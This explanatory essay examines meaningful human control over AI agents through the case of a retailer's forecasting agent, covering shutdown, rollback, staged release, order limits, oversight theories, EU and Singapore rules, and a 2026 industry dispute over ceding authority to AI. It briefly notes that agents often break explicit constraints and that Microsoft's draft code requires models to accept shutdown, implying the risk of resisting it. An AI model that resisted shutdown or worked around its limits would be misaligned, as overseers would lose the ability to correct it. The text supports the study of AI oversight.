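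Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Only tests of the trained models can show whether they meet these requirements. Even after testing, an external way to halt the models would be worth keeping in case some had learned the rule imperfectly.

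A halt ends the run, while a pause keeps its state so that it can resume. Either can leave work half done. If the planner stops her agent while it is installing a new forecast, 60 shops might be using the new model and 140 the old one. The agent therefore needs a planned way to stop, such as finishing or reversing the installation first. Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem with scheduled interruptions. An agent that people switch off at two every morning should prepare for it, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no interruption will come. They say scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

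Rolling back means restoring an earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this easy for the agent's own code, because every version it keeps stays in the archive. The planner would have to restore the agent's data-cleaning code and notes as well as March's forecasting model, or the next retraining may repeat the mistake. The sales records are harder to correct, since they now include weeks in which shops ordered too few strawberries. She can't undo those weeks, but she can mark them so that later models do not learn from them.

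### Releasing in stages

Staged deployment limits how much has to be undone. The planner might first run a new model alongside the old one without letting it place orders, then use it in 10 of her 200 shops, and then in the rest. Suppose a faulty model has a 1% chance of causing a visible problem in each shop each day, independently across shops and days. The trial in 10 shops would then have about a 51% chance of revealing the fault within a week and about a 95% chance within 30 days.

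If the agent replaces the model every night, each version gets only 10 shop-days, and the chance falls to about 10%. The agent can keep learning every night, but it has to release new versions much less often for the trials to be useful. The planner should also compare how often products run out in the 10 trial shops and in the others, because forecast error would again hide the strawberry mistake.

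Some actions cannot be reversed, however carefully the model was released. An order becomes final when the supplier's van leaves, so the last useful control is in the ordering software. The planner could set the software to hold any order more than 20% below normal until she has reviewed it, and to send the normal quantity if she doesn't reply by the evening deadline.

Whether the control works then depends on how "normal" is defined. Suppose the agent's strawberry orders fall by 3% a night. If the software compares each order with the previous day's, it will never hold one, and the orders will shrink until the shelves are nearly empty. If it compares them with the last month of orders that she checked herself, it will hold the eighth order. But it will also hold many legitimate orders in September, when the strawberry season ends.

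## What does meaningful human control require when nobody watches each step?

The limit on strawberry orders works while the planner sleeps because she chose it beforehand. The debate over whether such a limit counts as control began among campaigners, lawyers and philosophers discussing weapons.

### The argument over weapons

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that near-future robots would not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that letting a machine decide who dies was wrong in itself, however well the machine performed. They also argued that there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible for an unlawful killing, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

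The campaign group Article 36 summed up these concerns in a demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one.

Peter Asaro and others held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But Roorda thought commanders could make enough of these decisions in advance by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons.

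Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since a person can control an action without being near it in time or space. They also note that someone in the loop may control very little, for example if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to judge whether it could follow the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She may be unable to judge these things even if she is ordered to consider them.

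### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who knows he should go into the street to help someone but can't do it fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Their account treats the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turns the two tests into conditions for control.

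The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would change if the room got warmer. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies gave the right answers but failed this test. It relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

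The planner's agent makes the same kind of mistake. It tracks sales, while the planner's reason for ordering strawberries is that people want them.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

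One person has to meet both halves of this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they all mean well. The retailer could easily have the same problem. The agent's developers know that it learns from sales records but leave its use to the customer, while the planner knows the orders are her responsibility but thinks the forecasts measure demand.

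Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve every action. Tracking depends on how the system behaves across many circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred, while each approval covers one output in one set of circumstances. Tracing depends on a person's understanding, which they can acquire before the run starts. Approvals may contribute to both conditions, but approving every action doesn't guarantee either.

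Designers can also meet the conditions by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control on a road with separate cycle lanes. The retailer could similarly count stock every hour, so that a shortage never looks like a lack of customer interest.

Meaningful control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control in this sense, and is clearly guilty for that reason. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count, which is a moral or political decision. For example, the planner may want full shelves, the finance department less waste, and the fruit farmer steady orders.

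### Control set in advance

An agent can respond correctly to every immediate reason and still fail to serve the purpose of its work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings, each time for a good immediate reason such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal looks wrong, but the research leader cares a great deal about her students and would never have chosen this outcome.

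The full diary is a proximal reason, close to one action and narrow in scope. Her commitment to her students is a distal reason, which applies to the whole pattern. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing actions one at a time can't supply the distal reasons, so a person has to state them before the agent begins. They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It covers four things, which the planner might fill in like this:

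- purposes: forecast what customers want to buy, including what they couldn't find
- boundaries: retrain freely, but don't change the ordering rules
- considerations: an empty shelf is worse than a few unsold crates, except for food that spoils within a day
- triggers for calling a person: any product that sells out before noon three days in a row

After each period of work, the overseer reviews what happened and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be incomplete, and they present this oversight as an addition to stopping and correcting the agent. The last item on her list specifies when she has to step in.

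This can fail in two obvious ways. First, the planner can write down only what she has thought of, so if she never considered empty shelves, they won't be in the agenda and she will have to find the problem when she inspects the results. Second, the agenda has no effect unless the agent's training or limits in the surrounding software make the agent follow it. Agents often break explicit constraints, so she would need some software limits as well as the written agenda.

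Baum and colleagues also address a worry raised by Herman Veluwenkamp. If a system tracks reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of wasting food, then the tracking can't show which person is in control. They reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to a role. Food waste is the planner's concern here because she runs the ordering. They accept that this restricts the theory to cases where someone clearly occupies such a role.

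### What to build and whom to appoint

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties that designers can work on, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as test cases.

The first property is an explicit domain of use. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary, because a system may be capable of things it shouldn't be used for. Everybody knows that a hammer shouldn't be used to injure someone, but the boundary for a hiring system is much less obvious. Designers have to work it out with the people affected, including applicants who want some say in how the system represents them.

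The second requirement is that people and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a car's software hands control to a driver who believes the car is still in charge, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may define "competence" differently, and the software may be built on a third definition.

The third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it.

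The fourth is a set of explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone making a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but without such links nobody could check whether that condition is met.

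These properties describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the person doing the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what she needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
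- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk
- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk

A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives the overseer no causal power. Self-control fails if the overseer is exhausted or the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the first three conditions and use them to do harm. The four needs that Passi and Singh drew from their laboratory fieldwork overlap with the first two conditions but leave out the overseer's state of mind and motives.

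Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible and has the right intentions. An overseer who lacks power or knowledge isn't morally responsible for the outcome, even if oversight is her job.

### What a nightly click achieves

Suppose the agent presents a new forecasting model and its forecast error every night, and the planner clicks "approve" or "refuse". The first four rows of the table apply the design properties to this example, and the last four apply the conditions for an overseer.

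| Requirement | What the click provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit domain of use | She approves a model without setting any limits on its use | Fails |
| Compatible representations | The agent treats sales as demand, and she doesn't know it | Fails |
| Responsibility within authority and ability | She may refuse, but can't tell when she should | Authority only |
| Links to human decisions | The log leads back to her click, but not to the choice to treat sales as demand | Partly passes |
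| Causal power | Refusing keeps the old model in use | Passes |
| Epistemic access | She sees a smaller error and no count of empty shelves | Fails |
| Self-control | She can concentrate on one request, but perhaps not on the last of forty | Depends on workload |
| Fitting intentions | She wants good forecasts, unless her bonus depends on the error figure | Usually passes |

Of the requirements for meaningful control, the click best meets the power to refuse and a record of the decision, which would make her look responsible if the shops lost money. It least meets the requirement for knowledge, without which she wouldn't deserve the blame.

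Defining demand in the instruction would fix most of the first two failures, and a daily count of products that sold out would give her much of the knowledge she lacks. If the log also recorded who chose the definition, an investigator could find the decision that mattered. More clicks would not fix the failures, but with these three changes she could reasonably review the forecasts once a week, as long as the limit on unusual orders protected the shops between reviews.

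Some well-meant changes could make her less effective. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrules the system may stop overruling it. If the retailer wants written reasons, it should also ask for them when she approves the system's decisions. They also warn against giving one person conflicting roles, as when a recruiter must both pick the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings. A planner with a target for forecast error has a similar conflict.

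### Can anyone measure it?

The table and its sources use words like "enough" and "partly", so a company could declare almost any arrangement sufficient. Sterz and colleagues define causal power and knowledge as "sufficient" for the context and deliberately leave open how much that is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say that people have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

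*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' options, which range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The planner's nightly click would pass a checklist, because there is a person, a button and a log.

Tracking is the easier condition to test because a tester can change the facts and see how the system responds. In the invented shop described earlier, a tester could keep the stock at 60 punnets while raising the number of customers who want strawberries from 60 to 100 and then to 140, so that the shelf empties earlier each time. If the forecast stays at 60, the agent isn't tracking demand. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an agent that passed all 50 such tests might still fail in up to about 6% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level, and the tests cover only the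 reasons that somebody thought to vary.

Measuring how reliably the overseer catches errors takes longer. Suppose a colleague plants ten faulty forecasts and the planner catches eight. Her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 60 planted forecasts, or more than a year at one a week. By then the agent, and probably the planner's habits, would have changed.

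The objection is partly right, because nobody can certify a precise amount of meaningful control, and any certificate would soon be out of date. But gross failures are easy to find. One test with the invented shop would reveal the strawberry mistake, and an overseer who misses nine out of ten planted errors is not a safeguard, however uncertain the estimate.

### Oversight as reassurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policy documents and argues that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies also create a false sense of security, which leads governments to adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and they relieve vendors and policymakers of accountability for the results.

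The evidence on approvals supports much of this, at least for routine requests and distracted reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which people caught a system's mistakes. They warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has defined effective oversight. That is a fair reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, because a rule can reassure the public long before anyone checks whether its overseers meet the four conditions.

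Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions, which should have evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on them for it. For the retailer, this would mean testing whether the planner can spot faulty forecasts before connecting the agent to the ordering system. If she couldn't, the company would need another safeguard or a less autonomous agent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' first property also leaves room for deciding that a system is unacceptable in a given setting.

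### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the comparison for accidents in complex automated systems, where blame may fall on a person who had little control over what happened. A summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that the human crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. The planner is an obvious candidate for this blame because her name is beside every faulty model.

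The accounts of meaningful control provide an answer to this in principle. If responsibility may not exceed authority and ability, the planner shouldn't be blamed for an error she had no way of seeing. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she wasn't responsible for it. Several people can also share responsibility, each for what they had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent.

Suppose the developer knew that the agent confused shortages with low demand but warned no one. The retailer then gave the planner ten minutes to approve 40 models, or 15 seconds each, and she approved them all. The developer is responsible for the missing warning and the retailer for the impossible workload. Van den Hoven argues that an operator, such as a pilot, has a duty to check beforehand whether the equipment will let her do her job properly, or to have someone check it for her. If the planner knew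 that 15 seconds was too little time, she should have said so, and she may bear some responsibility for her silence rather than for the approvals. Designers have a matching duty to make it feasible for operators to check their equipment.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deploying organisations and users should share the work of oversight, but find that nearly all of it now falls on users. Companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them few ways to do it.

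Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that responsibility shared among many people can become so diffuse that none of them feels it. The tracing condition therefore requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The retailer could divide the duties among three organisations, but it should still be able to name that person.

Naming someone as responsible also won't help if she has no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. The study measured how participants felt, not the quality of their oversight, but it suggests that making someone formally accountable while taking away her options weakens the sense of ownership that tracing requires.

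Baum and colleagues hold users more accountable than the others do. They argue that a person who sets an agent's agenda must answer for what it does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering for it means explaining and justifying her choices to those affected, not accepting blame. The distinction is sound, but a company looking for someone to dismiss may ignore it, and the person who wrote the agenda could become the next crumple zone. None of these theories can prevent that without rules that also bind the developer and the employer.

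### What the law requires

The most prominent such rules are in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both.

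Sterz and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament approved. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar means

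Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance can count as oversight under Article 14, although the overseer would still need a way to intervene. The Act also requires deploying organisations to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so the duty doesn't fall on the overseer alone.

Sterz and colleagues compare the list with their four conditions and find it uneven. It is very concrete about a stop button but vague about understanding. It names one of many psychological biases and barely addresses intentions. It covers the system's output but not its input, where the strawberry mistake lies.

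These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but kept the specific training requirements for high-risk systems.

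Article 14 would probably not cover the planner's agent, because demand forecasting is not among the areas that Legal 500 lists. If the retailer used the same forecasts to manage its staff, it would have to reconsider whether the article applies, because the list includes workforce management. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear when a system that retrains itself every night would meet that condition.

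Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a framework for organisations that deploy them. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data before deployment, and defining the important checkpoints that need human approval. It also covers technical controls throughout the agent's life, and information and training for users. This is closer to what the planner needs than a general duty of oversight, because it starts by limiting what the agent can access and reserves approval for a few decisions. However, the framework is voluntary.

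### The dispute of November 2026

The planner delegates one task in one company, but in November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand AI much larger decisions. The news site Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, including critics' concern that ceding decisions would gradually erode human free will. Anthropic disputed the account, and its spokesperson said that chief executive Dario Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

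The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that two rivals had already spoken against such a transfer. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

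Amodei replied on 26 November that it was "absurd" to attribute the idea to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He mainly argues that people have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive than democracy, and that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He applies the same reasoning to government by AI. He distinguishes this from using AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug, because a machine that does a task isn't running the world. He also complained that some chief executives call AI "just a tool" while their products work no differently.

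The Straits Times reports this alongside two earlier remarks by Amodei. In February he spoke of wanting to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. A forecast he made in late 2024 had AI systems as "the leaders" and humans taking their orders. The first remark is compatible with the distinction between tasks and government if he meant tasks such as driving. The second is harder to reconcile with it, although it was a prediction rather than a recommendation.

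All three men have publicly opposed handing government to AI, and they run organisations that build systems to take over more tasks. They leave unsettled where a task ends. The planner asked only for better forecasts, but an agent that decides for itself how to weigh unsold crates against empty shelves also decides how much food the company throws away.
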